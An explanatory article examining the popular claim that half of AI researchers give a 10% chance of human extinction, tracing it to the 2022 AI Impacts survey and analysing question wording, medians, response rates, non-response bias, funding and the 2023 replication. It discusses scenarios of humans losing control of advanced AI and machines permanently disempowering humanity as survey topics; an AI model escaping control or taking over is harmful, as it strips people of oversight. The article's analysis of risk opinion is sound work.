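# Melanie Mitchell's fact-check of the claim that half of AI researchers see a 10% chance of human extinction

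## Tracing the statistic to its source

In early 2023, people at conferences, on television and in opinion pages repeated the claim that half of artificial intelligence (AI) researchers believe AI has at least a 10% chance of wiping out humanity. The figure comes from a survey of machine learning researchers run in the summer of 2022 by AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, checked the claim in the spring of 2023 and wrote that she was "not convinced". Other writers rejected it outright, and people who want AI development to slow down have continued to use it.

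Some people fear that humans will one day build machines more capable than themselves, fail to give them the right goals, and lose control of them. This has never happened, so nobody can calculate its probability from past cases, as an insurer does with house fires. Any probability of extinction is a judgement, so the statistic's reliability depends on how qualified the respondents were and how they understood the question.

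### The claim in early 2023

The claim was already circulating at the end of 2022. It gained momentum after Tristan Harris made it the main argument of a popular talk, according to Mathias Sundin's Warp News article *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*. Harris gave the talk with Aza Raskin, his co-founder at the Center for Humane Technology. Many people knew them from the Netflix documentary *The Social Dilemma*. They spoke to a private gathering of technologists and decision-makers in San Francisco on 9 March 2023, according to the notice in Lifeboat Foundation's *The A.I. Dilemma*.

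Harris opened the talk with the figure, which he said had surprised him. According to The Singju Post's transcript, he said that half of AI researchers put the chance that humanity dies out through "our inability to control AI" at 10% or more. He then asked his listeners whether they would board a plane if half the engineers who made it saw a 10% chance of everyone on board going down. Sundin's phrase "main argument" is a little too strong, though, because the two speakers soon set aside what they called the AGI apocalypse (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with the full range of human abilities). They thought it was a real concern, but they spent most of the talk on other things, mainly the AI systems then reaching the public and the race between the companies releasing them.

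NBC's Lester Holt gave a more careful version the same month, telling viewers that nearly half of the researchers in a recent survey saw at least a 10% chance of "an extremely bad outcome like human extinction". When Holt asked Raskin for his own view, Raskin said he didn't know and repeated the aeroplane comparison. Holt said he wouldn't board.

Two more versions appeared on 24 March. The podcast page for the talk, Center for Humane Technology's *The AI Dilemma* (2023), lists the claim first among its "major takeaways" and doesn't mention a survey. *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill* (Harari, Harris and Raskin, 2023), published in the New York Times, begins with the aeroplane and then gives the survey as its basis. Yuval Noah Harari, the historian who wrote *Sapiens*, had joined Harris and Raskin for this version. The three now described the respondents as "over 700 top academics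 and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies", and said that half of them put the chance of extinction, "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", at 10% or more.

Harris shared a video of the talk on 13 April. In the thread promoting it, he posted a picture of a crashed aeroplane and the words "50% thought there was a 10% chance EVERYONE DIES", which Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a writer on media panics about technology, reproduced in Techdirt's *Like The Social Dilemma Did, The AI Dilemma Seeks To Mislead You*. In *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, a Time essay of 25 April, the physicist Max Tegmark (2023) asked readers to suppose that half of all astronomers gave an approaching asteroid at least a 10% chance of killing everyone. He made the claim about AI twice, first of "half of AI researchers" and later of "half of all AI researchers".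 Futurism quoted the number from Tegmark, two steps from its source, without commenting on the survey.

| Version | Whose view | What happens | Cause | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk, 9 March (The Singju Post) | 50% of AI researchers | Humans go extinct | Human inability to control AI | Aeroplane |
| NBC interview, March | Nearly half of the researchers in a survey | An extremely bad outcome, such as extinction | AI | Aeroplane |
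| Podcast page, 24 March (Center for Humane Technology) | Half of AI researchers | Humans go extinct | Inability to control AI | None |
| New York Times, 24 March (Harari and colleagues) | Half of "over 700 top academics and researchers" | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Future AI systems | Aeroplane |
| Time, 25 April (Tegmark) | Half of AI researchers, then half of all AI researchers | Human extinction | AI | Asteroid |

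Some of this is ordinary shortening, but two changes alter the meaning. The group changes from people who answered a survey to a whole profession, and the outcome narrows from "extremely bad" or "disempowerment" to extinction. Humanity could lose all say over its future, which would be terrible, without going extinct. Tegmark did not tell readers of Time that the respondents might have had this in mind, and they could find out only by following his link to the survey.

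The aeroplane comparison probably did as much as the number to make the claim memorable. Sundin objects that neither the aeroplane nor a blueprint for it exists. Nobody in 2023 knew how to build a machine much smarter than people, so he thinks asking researchers about its dangers was like asking the Wright brothers about the risks of flying in a jumbo jet. That objection weakens as such machines come nearer. Harris and Raskin's comparison has another flaw that seems to me harder to fix. Its engineers built the aircraft they are judging and have drawings, tests and accident records for it, whereas the survey's respondents had written conference papers on many kinds of machine learning and were estimating the effects of future machines of no particular design.

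The aeroplane comparison would still work at 5%, the lower of the survey's median answers, because few people would board a plane with that chance of crashing. Someone who takes the estimates seriously at all has grounds for alarm at either figure. But the comparison implies, without argument, that the estimates are as reliable as an engineer's.

### The survey behind it

The essays in the New York Times and Time both link the claim to the same web page, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022).

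Katja Grace and Ben Weinstein-Raun ran this survey (the "2022 survey" from here on), largely as a repeat of one from 2016. They emailed about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences, and accepted answers from 12 June to 3 August 2022. They received 738 responses, some partial. Each participant got a random subset of the questions to keep the survey to a reasonable length, so far fewer than 738 people answered some of them. Several questions concerned "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), the survey's term for unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The results went online on 4 August, a day after the survey closed. In a blog post that day, *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, Grace (2022) called the report preliminary and invited readers to download the anonymised data and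 do their own analysis.

The linked survey contains more than one possible source for the claim. Holt's wording on NBC fits a question about the long-run effects of HLMI, on which 48% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to the outcome "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The talk's wording fits a separate question about human inability to control AI, which had a median answer of 10%. The essay by Harari and colleagues describes the danger in terms closest to a third question, on extinction from AI advances in general, but the median answer there was 5%, and the essay's 10% figure matches the question about control.

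Grace co-founded AI Impacts, whose connections have become part of the dispute. Weiss-Blatt points out in Techdirt that the project's fiscal sponsor was the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the Berkeley organisation of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known advocates of the view that AI will kill everyone. Other money came from funders interested in far-off AI scenarios, including Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The FTX Future Fund, a charity of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had pledged up to $250,000 for the repeat survey. AI Impacts thanks the fund for its encouragement but says the money never came because FTX went bankrupt.

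Weiss-Blatt infers an "inherent bias" and compares the team's work on AI safety to an anti-vaccine activist's research on vaccine safety. According to Weiss-Blatt, Grace thinks AI is fairly likely to destroy humanity. That is a good reason to read the questions closely, but not to dismiss the answers, which came from other people. AI Impacts had also put the data online, which allowed Weiss-Blatt to make her own counts. Most of the questions date from 2016, so they weren't written with the arguments of 2023 in mind, although the two that explicitly mention extinction were new in 2022.

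### Mitchell's check

Mitchell was already a long-standing critic of exaggeration about AI when she checked the claim. She had written the 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*, and her newsletter has nearly the same name. Mind Matters (2021) reported on her article about misconceptions in the field, in which she recalled that 2020 was supposed to be the year of the self-driving car. In a public conversation at Princeton with the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, she gave the example of asking ChatGPT for a picture of a room without an elephant. The picture included an elephant, but the chatbot assured her that it did not. The transcript is in Narayanan and Mitchell's *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*.

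Mitchell has continued to write on these themes. In July 2025 she wrote a column for Science on why chatbots misbehave "in all kinds of ways", so she does not treat worrying behaviour in AI systems as an invention of the press. That September she answered Thomas Friedman's New York Times columns on AI with a post called "Magical Thinking on AI". She is a sceptic about AI hype, and her leanings need to be allowed for, as do those of AI Impacts. Anyone with the data can repeat her count, and Weiss-Blatt's.

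Mitchell subtitled her post "Fact-checking a widespread claim" and phrased its title as a question about whether half of AI researchers believe there's a 10% chance of AI killing us all. By late May 2023, AI Impacts had listed ten notable places that had cited the survey behind the claim, five of them in the New York Times and others in Bloomberg, the Economist, Vox and Politico. The post was out by the time Weiss-Blatt quoted it in an article that upcarta, a site that collects reading recommendations, dates to 26 April 2023.

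Mitchell traced the claim to the 2022 survey and checked how many people the "half" referred to. Weiss-Blatt quotes the result: "81 people estimated the probability as 10% or higher." They were half of the 162 people who answered the question about human inability to control AI, but the popular claim presented them as half of all AI researchers.

Mitchell's verdict, "not convinced", is milder than those of the critics who cited her. Weiss-Blatt called the claim false, in capitals, and asked the New York Times and Time to print corrections. Sundin called it a factoid, meaning a false claim that people believe, and referred readers to Mitchell's post. Upcarta's *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* (2023) dates his article to 9 May, and the computer scientist Michael Wooldridge recommended it the next day. Sundin also acknowledged that the survey was one data point among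 many and that people should not ignore it.

Mitchell's verdict is the most modest of these and the easiest to defend. A small number of answers is a reason to doubt a statement about all AI researchers. Calling the statement false would require some evidence that the researchers who did not answer think otherwise, and the number who did answer is not evidence of that.

### Later repetition

The statistic remained in use. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its website cites the 2022 survey on a page of expert opinion titled *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*. The wording there is better than most of what circulated in 2023, because it gives the year of the survey, attributes the 48% to "respondents", and quotes the outcome as "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" instead of shortening it to extinction.

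It also describes the survey as one of "738 attendees" of NeurIPS and ICML. But AI Impacts invited people who had published papers at the two conferences, whether or not they attended, and many attendees of such conferences have no paper there. Weiss-Blatt made the same mistake in 2023, when she wrote that AI Impacts contacted "attendees", so people on both sides have made it. The 738 is also the total for the whole survey, and by Sundin's count 559 people answered the question that produced the 48%.

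By September 2026 the 10% figure was in the news again, this time from individual estimates rather than a survey. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. The article also gives estimates from other well-known people, including 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. Unlike Hubinger's estimate, the extinction questions in the 2022 survey had no time limit.

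## Comparing the claim with the questions asked

Three questions in the 2022 survey could be the source of the claim. They differ in what counts as a disaster, what causes it and what respondents had to assume. People who repeated the statistic rarely said which question they meant.

### The three questions and their results

All participants received the five-outcome question. They had to assume that HLMI would exist at some point and divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. These ranged from "extremely good" (for example, a rapid rise in human flourishing) to "extremely bad" (for example, extinction). AI Impacts reports a median of 5% for "extremely bad" and a mean of 14%. A quarter of respondents gave it a 0% chance, and 48% gave it at least 10%.

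The mean is so much higher than the median because a minority gave very high estimates. In AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023), 9% of respondents thought an extremely bad outcome at least 50% likely, up from 3% in 2016. The post also explains that a median of 5% means the researcher with the middle estimate gives disaster a 5% chance. People commonly misread it as meaning that 5% of researchers expect disaster.

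Grace came to think that the levels of badness in this question were "ambiguous in retrospect", so for 2022 she added two questions that explicitly mention extinction. A different random group answered each. One group estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and its median answer was 5%. The other group estimated the probability of the same outcome but considered only one way it could happen, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems", and its median answer was 10%.

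| Question | Outcome | Cause | Must respondents assume HLMI? | Median | Share at 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-outcome | Extremely bad, with extinction as an example | HLMI | Yes | 5% | 48% |
| General extinction | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Any future AI advances | No | 5% | Under half |
| Control | Extinction or similar disempowerment | Human inability to control advanced AI | No | 10% | At least half |

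### Where "half" comes from

The 48% on the five-outcome question rounds up to "half". The control question's median of 10% also gives "half", because at least half of the answers must be at or above the median.

The share of respondents who gave at least 10% may be well over half, because people tend to choose round numbers when they estimate probabilities. If 40 of 100 respondents answer below 10%, 25 answer exactly 10% and 35 answer higher, the median is 10%, but 60% gave at least 10% and only 35% gave more than 10%. Calculating those shares requires the raw data, not just the median. The difference between them also shows why the choice between "at least" and "more than" matters. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues use both expressions for the same figures in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, their journal paper on the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

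Mitchell's count of 81 people out of 162 is exactly half, which is a little odd. With an even number of answers, the median is normally the average of the middle two, here the 81st and 82nd from the bottom. If only 81 people gave 10% or more, the 81st answer was below 10%, so the 82nd must have been above 10% for the median to be 10%. That would mean nobody answered exactly 10%, which is hard to believe of 162 people. The 81 may simply be half of 162, inferred from the median, in which case the number at 10% or more was probably higher and "half" is a slight understatement for this group.

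The general extinction question can't yield "half" in this way. Its median answer was 5%, so at least 75 of the 149 answers were 5% or lower and at most 74 can have been 10% or higher.

So each popular version fits one question and misstates another. Harris and Raskin's line about our inability to control AI fits the control question, though it omits disempowerment, and its 10% is twice the median for the general question. Techdirt notes that they cited the survey three times in the talk, switching between "future AI systems" and human inability to control them as the cause. Holt's "nearly half" would be too low for the control question, and the New York Times essay's 10% is too high for the general question, whose wording it follows. Tegmark named no cause except AI, so his "half" could be the 48% rounded up or the control question's result without the mention of control.

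Sundin assumes that all of them meant the control question, and accuses them of choosing the one with twice the risk. That charge is weaker than it looks, because the five-outcome question, which far more people answered, also supports "nearly half". A writer who wanted an alarming number could have used that question almost as effectively. Mitchell's count covers only the control question, so it doesn't affect the 48% from the five-outcome question.

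### Extinction, disempowerment and HLMI

None of the three questions was about extinction alone. On the five-outcome question, extinction was an example of an extremely bad result, and a respondent could reasonably have included a permanent world dictatorship or a war that killed billions in the same category. The other two questions covered extinction or disempowerment, which can only raise the answer. Someone who saw a 2% chance that AI kills everyone, and an 8% chance that machines take over for good and leave people alive but powerless, would have answered 10%, which the popular version of the claim treats as a 10% chance of extinction.

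AI Impacts explains the wider wording in its *FAQ*, which Grace wrote in 2025. The team was interested in anything that would effectively end humanity, not only scenarios in which everyone dies. That is a sensible thing to want to know, but it means we can't tell from the survey how much of any answer was for extinction.

Grace has become more cautious on this point. In 2022 she took the high answers to the new questions as a sign that people who gave high numbers for "extremely bad" were "not just catastrophizing merely disastrous AI outcomes". In March 2023 AI Impacts guessed that much of the "extremely bad" share referred to extinction-level disasters. But similar medians from different groups don't prove that the groups were picturing the same events, and even if they were, the events would be "extinction or disempowerment", not extinction alone. By 2025 AI Impacts listed the uncertainty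 about what respondents meant among the survey's main limitations. Some respondents had written in about outcomes other than extinction, and in Grace's experience AI researchers commonly worry more about other things. She concluded that the share of the probability meant for literal extinction may be low, and that shortening the result to "risk of extinction" can mislead, especially if "extinction" and "disempowerment" bring different causes to mind.

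The assumption that HLMI will exist also matters. It makes each answer a conditional probability, the chance of an outcome if HLMI exists, which is usually higher than the overall chance. A researcher who thinks there is a 50% chance that HLMI will ever exist, and a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if it does, would put the overall chance of such an outcome from HLMI at 0.5 × 0.1, or 5%. For a researcher certain that HLMI will exist, both probabilities would be 10%.

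The correction is probably modest for the respondents as a group. Their combined forecast in the AI Impacts survey gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving by 2059 if science continued without major disruption, and the chance of its ever arriving must be higher. The definition also made HLMI easier to reach than it may sound, because respondents had to consider whether such machines were feasible, not whether anyone would adopt them. The assumption applies to the 48% but not to the control question's 10%, so it affects Holt's version of the claim but not the one in the talk.

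The five-outcome question had no date either and concerned "the long run". A respondent who expected nothing terrible for 300 years could honestly have answered 10% to any of the three questions. People who hear the aeroplane comparison will think of something sooner, because passengers find out within hours whether the engineers were right. AI Impacts did not add a version limited to the next 100 years until 2023.

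### The higher answer to the narrower question

The medians of the two extinction questions, 5% for the general question and 10% for the control question, contradict each other. Any case in which humans fail to control AI and die out as a result is also a case in which AI advances cause extinction. The general question also covers other routes, such as a terrorist using an AI system to design a plague, so its answer should be at least as high. Nobody with consistent beliefs could give both answers.

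No respondent had to make this mistake, because each person got only one of the two questions. AI Impacts suggests that the difference may be noise between the random groups. Grace, who called the result weird, added that the middle of the answers lay close to the divide between 5% and 10%. A small shift in the answers can therefore move the median from one to the other. With groups of about 150 people, chance typically moves a percentage by about four points either way. If 49% of all researchers would have answered 10% or more to both questions, the share could easily have been 46% in one group and 53% in the other. With most people writing 5% or 10%, the first group's median would be 5% and the second group's 10%, even though opinion in the two was nearly the same.

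AI Impacts also offers a psychological explanation, the representativeness heuristic, which is the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it fits a familiar picture. In the best-known example, from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, most people who read a description of a politically active woman called Linda thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. The added detail made the description more convincing but less probable. Because machines escaping human control are a familiar story, the question about control may have brought a disaster to mind more readily than the question about "future AI advances" did.

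The same reversal appeared in 2023 with much larger groups. Grace and colleagues found that 47% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance on the general question and 51% did on the control question, with medians again of 5% and 10%. This is only weak evidence against pure noise, since by a rough calculation chance would produce a gap that large about one time in ten. Another possibility, which AI Impacts doesn't mention, is that some respondents read the control question as asking how likely extinction would be if humans had already lost control. A higher answer would then be consistent with a lower one on the general question, but it would not be an estimate of the overall danger.

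Whatever its cause, the reversal is a reason not to quote the 10% alone. Grace's blog post of August 2022 gave the two results together, as 5–10%. The talk and the newspapers gave only the higher figure.

### Objections to the framing

Two machine learning researchers objected to the questions when AI Impacts ran a near-identical survey in 2023. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes both. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. He liked some of them, but thought many came "from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He objected to having to assume HLMI, which not every researcher takes for granted, and argued that almost any answer given on that assumption could be used to support an alarming conclusion. He wanted careful analysis of each risk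 instead, and doubted that most respondents had done any. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam answered the survey and regretted it. He complained of "baseless speculation about human extinction" that didn't specify a mechanism, a timeframe or, clearly, what the AI could do.

Grace replied that it matters whether most AI researchers consider the danger a real concern, and that the subject deserves at least one survey, though not to the exclusion of everything else. In the AI Impacts FAQ, she argues that even rough guesses are enough to disprove what people used to say, that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. She adds that governments have to act on some guess about the future, whether or not they admit it, and that without good models the guesses of many well-informed people are often better than those of whoever is in charge. She does not present the numbers as reliable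 forecasts. The 2022 questionnaire likewise mentioned "substantial uncertainties" and asked only for "current best guesses".

Dietterich is right that the five-outcome question assumes HLMI, and the popular claim dropped that assumption. But respondents were still free to report no danger, and a quarter of them gave the worst outcome 0%. His objection is also weaker for the extinction questions, which didn't require the assumption. Van Erven's complaint is harder to answer for the general question, which could cover anything from a rogue superintelligence to a war fought with AI weapons. The control question names a cause, though a broad one, and it had the higher median. If AI Impacts is right that familiar stories sway respondents, describing a mechanism could raise the estimates.

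More recently, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) criticized the request for a probability in *What are AI researchers worried about?* They object that the 2023 survey treated researchers as people with special access to the future, and say that its framing reveals very little about their diversity or uncertainty. The second objection is overstated, since the answers published for 2022 range from zero to above 50%, which is a great deal of diversity. Their better point is that a questionnaire can raise a subject that most researchers did not have in mind. When they had researchers name in their own words the one thing about AI that worried them most, only 3% gave an existential risk. The two results are compatible, because a person can think extinction 10% likely in the long run and still worry more about fraud next year.

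The popular claim also leaves out the good outcomes in the five-outcome question. On average, respondents gave 24% to an extremely good outcome and 26% to one that was good on balance, against 17% for bad on balance and 14% for extremely bad. That is 50% for good outcomes and 31% for bad ones, with the rest on neutral. Sundin parodied the claim by drawing the opposite headline from the same data: "50 percent chance that AI leads to paradise!" This headline is as loose as the original, because more than half of that 50% was for outcomes that were only good on balance. But Grace and colleagues found that 48% of the 2023 respondents who thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance.

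## Counting who answered and whom they represent

Critics also objected that the claim rested on so few people. Mitchell counted 81, Nirit Weiss-Blatt complained of a small sample, and Sundin put the response rate at 4%. A small random sample can still be accurate, but a sample of any size can be badly wrong if the people who answer think differently from those who don't.

### From 4,271 invitations to 162 answers

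The AI Impacts survey had 738 respondents, but only some of them answered each question that could be the source of the claim.

| Group | People | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | about 4,271 | 100% |
| Answered at least part of the survey | 738 | 17.3% |
| Answered the five-outcome question | 559 | 13.1% |
| Finished the survey | 536 | 12.5% |
| Answered the control question | 162 | 3.8% |
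| Answered the general extinction question | 149 | 3.5% |

Sundin got his 4% by dividing 162 by 4,271, the number of people invited. This is not a response rate for the control question, because AI Impacts assigned the extinction questions at random and most of the 738 respondents were never asked it. His other figure, 22% of the 738, has the same flaw. Weiss-Blatt also gives the 22% in Techdirt, but she avoids the mistake by noting that only a small percentage "were asked" the extinction questions.

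Grace and colleagues report that over 90% of the people who saw a question answered it, so at most 180 people saw the control question and at most 166 saw the general one. These are estimates, because the detailed figures on skipped questions come from 2023. Those 180 would be about a third of the people who finished the survey. If AI Impacts had randomly assigned the questions before sending its emails, it would have assigned the control question to about a third of the invitations, or some 1,430. The 162 answers would then give a response rate of 11%, or nearly 13% if everyone who saw the question answered it. A fair response rate for the control question is therefore 11% to 13%, about three times Sundin's figure but below the 17% for the survey as a whole.

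The rest of the gap comes from people who dropped out partway. In 2022, 202 people did, or 27%. In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace answers "No" when asked whether lots of people dropped out, but her figures are from 2023, when 5% did.

Most of the 179 people who didn't answer the five-outcome question probably left the survey early. In 2023 that question was on the third page, and nobody could skip it and continue. If the 2022 survey worked the same way, nearly everyone who dropped out did so at or before that question, since 559 people answered it and 536 finished the survey. Boredom is a likely cause, because almost everyone had started on questions about when AI would reach various milestones, each of which asked for three pairs of years and probabilities. But some people may also have read the words "human extinction" and closed the page in irritation. Among those who answered, 48% gave the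 worst outcome at least a 10% chance. That share would fall to 36% if all 179 nonrespondents had put the chance below 10%, and rise to 61% if they had all put it at 10% or more.

### Sampling error

Even a perfectly random sample differs a little from the group it comes from. For 162 answers split evenly, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, so "half" could be from 42% to 58%. For the 559 answers to the five-outcome question, the margin is about 4 points, so the 48% could be from 44% to 52%.

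Weiss-Blatt calls it "quite a stretch" to turn 81 people into half of all AI researchers, of whom she says there are hundreds of thousands. Her objection holds because the 162 people who answered were not a random sample of all AI researchers. The size of the profession matters little, since a random sample of 162 has practically the same margin of error whether it is drawn from 8,500 people or 300,000.

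Sundin also gives the number 81, but he may have taken it from Mitchell or halved 162 rather than counting the answers himself. He thanks a James Smith for calculating some of his figures, and some of those must come from the data, such as the 50 people who put an extremely bad outcome at 50% or higher. A recount of the published answers would show whether 81 is correct.

### The people who did not answer

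The margins above apply only if the people who answered are like the people who didn't. If their opinions differ, the result has non-response bias, which a margin of error doesn't account for.

If the 48% from the five-outcome question holds for all 738 people who took part, then 354 of them would give an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. The other 3,533 people invited did not respond. The share of everyone invited who hold this view would be 8% if none of the nonrespondents held it and 91% if all of them did. Counting the participants who dropped out as nonrespondents too widens the range to between 6% and 93%.

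The survey's error depends on how much more likely worried people were to answer than others. If *s* is the observed share of worried people, and they were *r* times as likely to answer as others, the true share is *s* / (*s* + *r*(1 − *s*)). For example, if *s* is 0.48 and *r* is 2, the true share would be 0.48 / 1.52, or about 32%.

| Worried people's likelihood of answering, compared with others | True share of worried people | Worried people who answered | Others who answered |
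|---|---|---|---|
| Half as likely | 65% | 13% | 26% |
| Equally likely | 48% | 17% | 17% |
| 1.5 times | 38% | 22% | 15% |
| Twice | 32% | 26% | 13% |
| 3 times | 24% | 35% | 12% |
| 8.3 times | 10% | 83% | 10% |

The figure of half depends heavily on who replied. If about a quarter of the worried researchers replied and an eighth of the rest, which is plausible for an emailed survey about the future of AI, the true figure would be about a third. But a true figure of 10% is very implausible, because the invited group would then have contained only 427 worried people, and 83% of them would have had to answer an unsolicited survey that 90% of their colleagues ignored. So the 2022 survey is weak evidence that half of these researchers were worried, but fairly strong evidence that more than a few were.

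### AI Impacts' defence

In the AI Impacts FAQ, Grace says concerned people "probably" did not inflate the results much. Most of her evidence comes from the 2023 survey, which she describes as very similar to the others.

In 2022, 8% to 9% of people responded to the first invitations, and repeated reminders brought that to about 17%, so the sample isn't made up only of enthusiasts who replied at once. Grace also varied the logos and affiliations on the invitations, using Oxford's and MIRI's among others, and left them off some. She saw no systematic difference in response rates, though she says this wasn't a careful experiment. Even a careful comparison of response rates could miss bias in the answers, because a MIRI logo that attracted 50 worried people and put off 50 sceptics would leave the rate unchanged. Comparing the answers given under each logo would be a better test.

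For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts described the topic only as "the future of AI progress" and sent at least four reminders. It also offered $50 after a trial in which the paid group responded at a substantially higher rate. Only about 15% of the people who opened the survey left without answering anything. The invitation did name some of the authors and link to earlier surveys, so recipients could find out more.

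The appendix to the paper by Grace and colleagues contains the most direct check on who took part. The team randomly sampled 369 people who responded in 2023 and 589 who didn't, and looked up public information about both groups. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average person invited, and people in Asia were 84% as likely.

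These differences are large, but most seem to have little to do with opinion. The median on the extinction questions was 5% in both industry and academia. Researchers with undergraduate degrees from Asia had a median of 10%, so more answers from them would probably have raised the result. Women gave less extreme forecasts in both directions, but they were only about a tenth of the group.

Margaret Mitchell (not Melanie Mitchell), chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, was invited to take the survey in 2023 and didn't respond. She told Scientific American that such surveys tend to attract people who get less email and people "keen to have their voices heard", and so more junior researchers. Senior people did respond less, but their answers were much the same. Of those with at least 1,000 citations, 59% gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, against 58% of all respondents.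 The figure was 48% among people with 20 or more years in their field, which gives her point a little support.

Grace concedes that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, and a few wrote to check that their colleagues had been invited. But only 10.3% of respondents in 2023 said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. If the share was the same in 2022 and all of those people were among the 48%, removing them would lower that figure only to 42%.

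She also looked at the people who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little", who are unlikely to have taken the survey out of passion for it. Their median answer on the extinction questions was still 5%. This is her best argument, but it doesn't support the number in the popular claim, because a median of 5% doesn't show that half of the group gave 10% or more. People who had thought about the subject a lot had a higher median, 9%.

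None of this measures what nonrespondents think. Two researchers in the same country with the same number of citations can hold opposite views on extinction, and one may delete the email because of their view. In 2024 AI Impacts provided a link where people who declined the survey could explain why. Only 12 did, and two mentioned wanting to prevent consequences they expected from such research. Grace suggests paying some people much more than $50 to see whether the additional respondents answer differently.

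### Whom the invitations reached

AI Impacts drew its sample from everyone with a paper at NeurIPS or ICML in 2021. It split these researchers at random with another group running its own survey, then emailed those in its half whose addresses it could find. Because the split was random, the results can represent roughly 8,500 people, twice the number invited, if non-response bias is small.

These people are experts in machine learning, unlike the respondents to most opinion polls about AI. But the New York Times's phrase "top academics" is wrong, because the list included every author of every paper, however junior. Weiss-Blatt points out that some respondents were undergraduate and graduate students. Grace and colleagues report that respondents had worked in their area of AI for a median of five years.

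The same essay described the respondents as being "behind the leading artificial intelligence companies". Some authors at these conferences work for such companies, but AI Impacts didn't select people by employer. If industry researchers were as reluctant to answer in 2022 as they were a year later, the survey under-represented the people the essay described.

"AI researchers" is also too broad. The list left out people who had no paper at either conference that year, including specialists who publish elsewhere and company researchers who don't publish. For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts added four more publication venues, and researchers from those venues gave similar answers, which suggests that the results may hold for technical researchers in general.

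It doesn't address Margaret Mitchell's other complaint. She told Scientific American that the wider 2023 list still omitted FAccT and AIES, two conferences on the ethics and social effects of AI, which she called the "top AI venues" for that subject. Her objection has some merit, because the question was about harm to humanity, and knowing how to train neural networks doesn't obviously prepare someone to answer it better than years of studying how AI systems affect people. Researchers at those conferences might well give lower numbers, since many of them work on present harms such as discrimination. But we can't know this from the survey, and a random sample of everyone in AI would include too few of them to change the result much.

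### The dispute over funding

Some critics are more suspicious of the organisation behind the survey than of its sample. Scientific American reports that AI Impacts has received money from backers of effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible and has increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Some researchers suggested that the movement had influenced the framing of the survey's questions. Weiss-Blatt adds in Techdirt that AI Impacts once had support from the Future of Life Institute, which Max Tegmark co-founded.

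Grace told Scientific American that such criticism is hard to prevent. "I guess I could probably denounce EA or something," she said. She added that she had written what she considers one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to wipe out humanity, and that her colleagues' beliefs vary more than people think.

Her reply in the AI Impacts FAQ is more practical. She says funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she sees little reason to please any particular funder. AI Impacts also paid much of the money it raised for the survey to respondents, to reduce non-response bias. She argues that it would be odd to spend $100,000 reducing a bias and then reintroduce it out of obligation to the donors.

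That is a good answer to the charge that AI Impacts distorted its results for money, but it doesn't address a milder complaint that accuses nobody of distortion. Donors who worry about extinction look for people who share their interests, and those people write surveys that ask about extinction. This funding can affect which questions researchers are asked, and perhaps who recognises the names on the invitation and replies.

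Weiss-Blatt also wrote in 2023 that it was "not a coincidence" that no peer-reviewed journal had published the survey. The Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research published it in October 2025, in a paper by Grace and colleagues, who name two of the funders Weiss-Blatt had listed. The same journal had already published the nearly identical 2016 survey in 2018.

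## Comparing the result with other surveys

A second survey can show whether the first result was due to chance. Surveying researchers from other conferences can also show whether the result depended on using NeurIPS and ICML, and changing the wording can show whether one odd phrase produced it. But more surveys can't reveal an error that they all share. If worried researchers are always twice as likely as others to answer, every survey's estimate will be too high by a similar amount, and the surveys will seem to confirm each other.

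### The 2023 survey

AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023, less than a year after the release of ChatGPT. It emailed about 20,000 people who had published the year before at six venues: NeurIPS and ICML again, three more conferences and a journal. About 1,600 emails bounced, and 2,778 people responded, or 15% of the working addresses. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, but an expected rate of only about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people.

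Every respondent again received the five-outcome question, along with one of three extinction questions assigned at random: the general question, the control question, or a new version of the general question with a 100-year limit.

| Question in 2023 | Answers | Median | Share at 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five-outcome ("extremely bad") | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| General extinction | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
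| Control | 661 | 10% | 51% |
| General extinction, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |

Mitchell objected that only 162 people had answered the control question. Now 661 had, and the median was the same. The margin of error on the 51% is about 4 points either way, so the "half" is unlikely to be due to chance, at least among the kind of people who answer these surveys.

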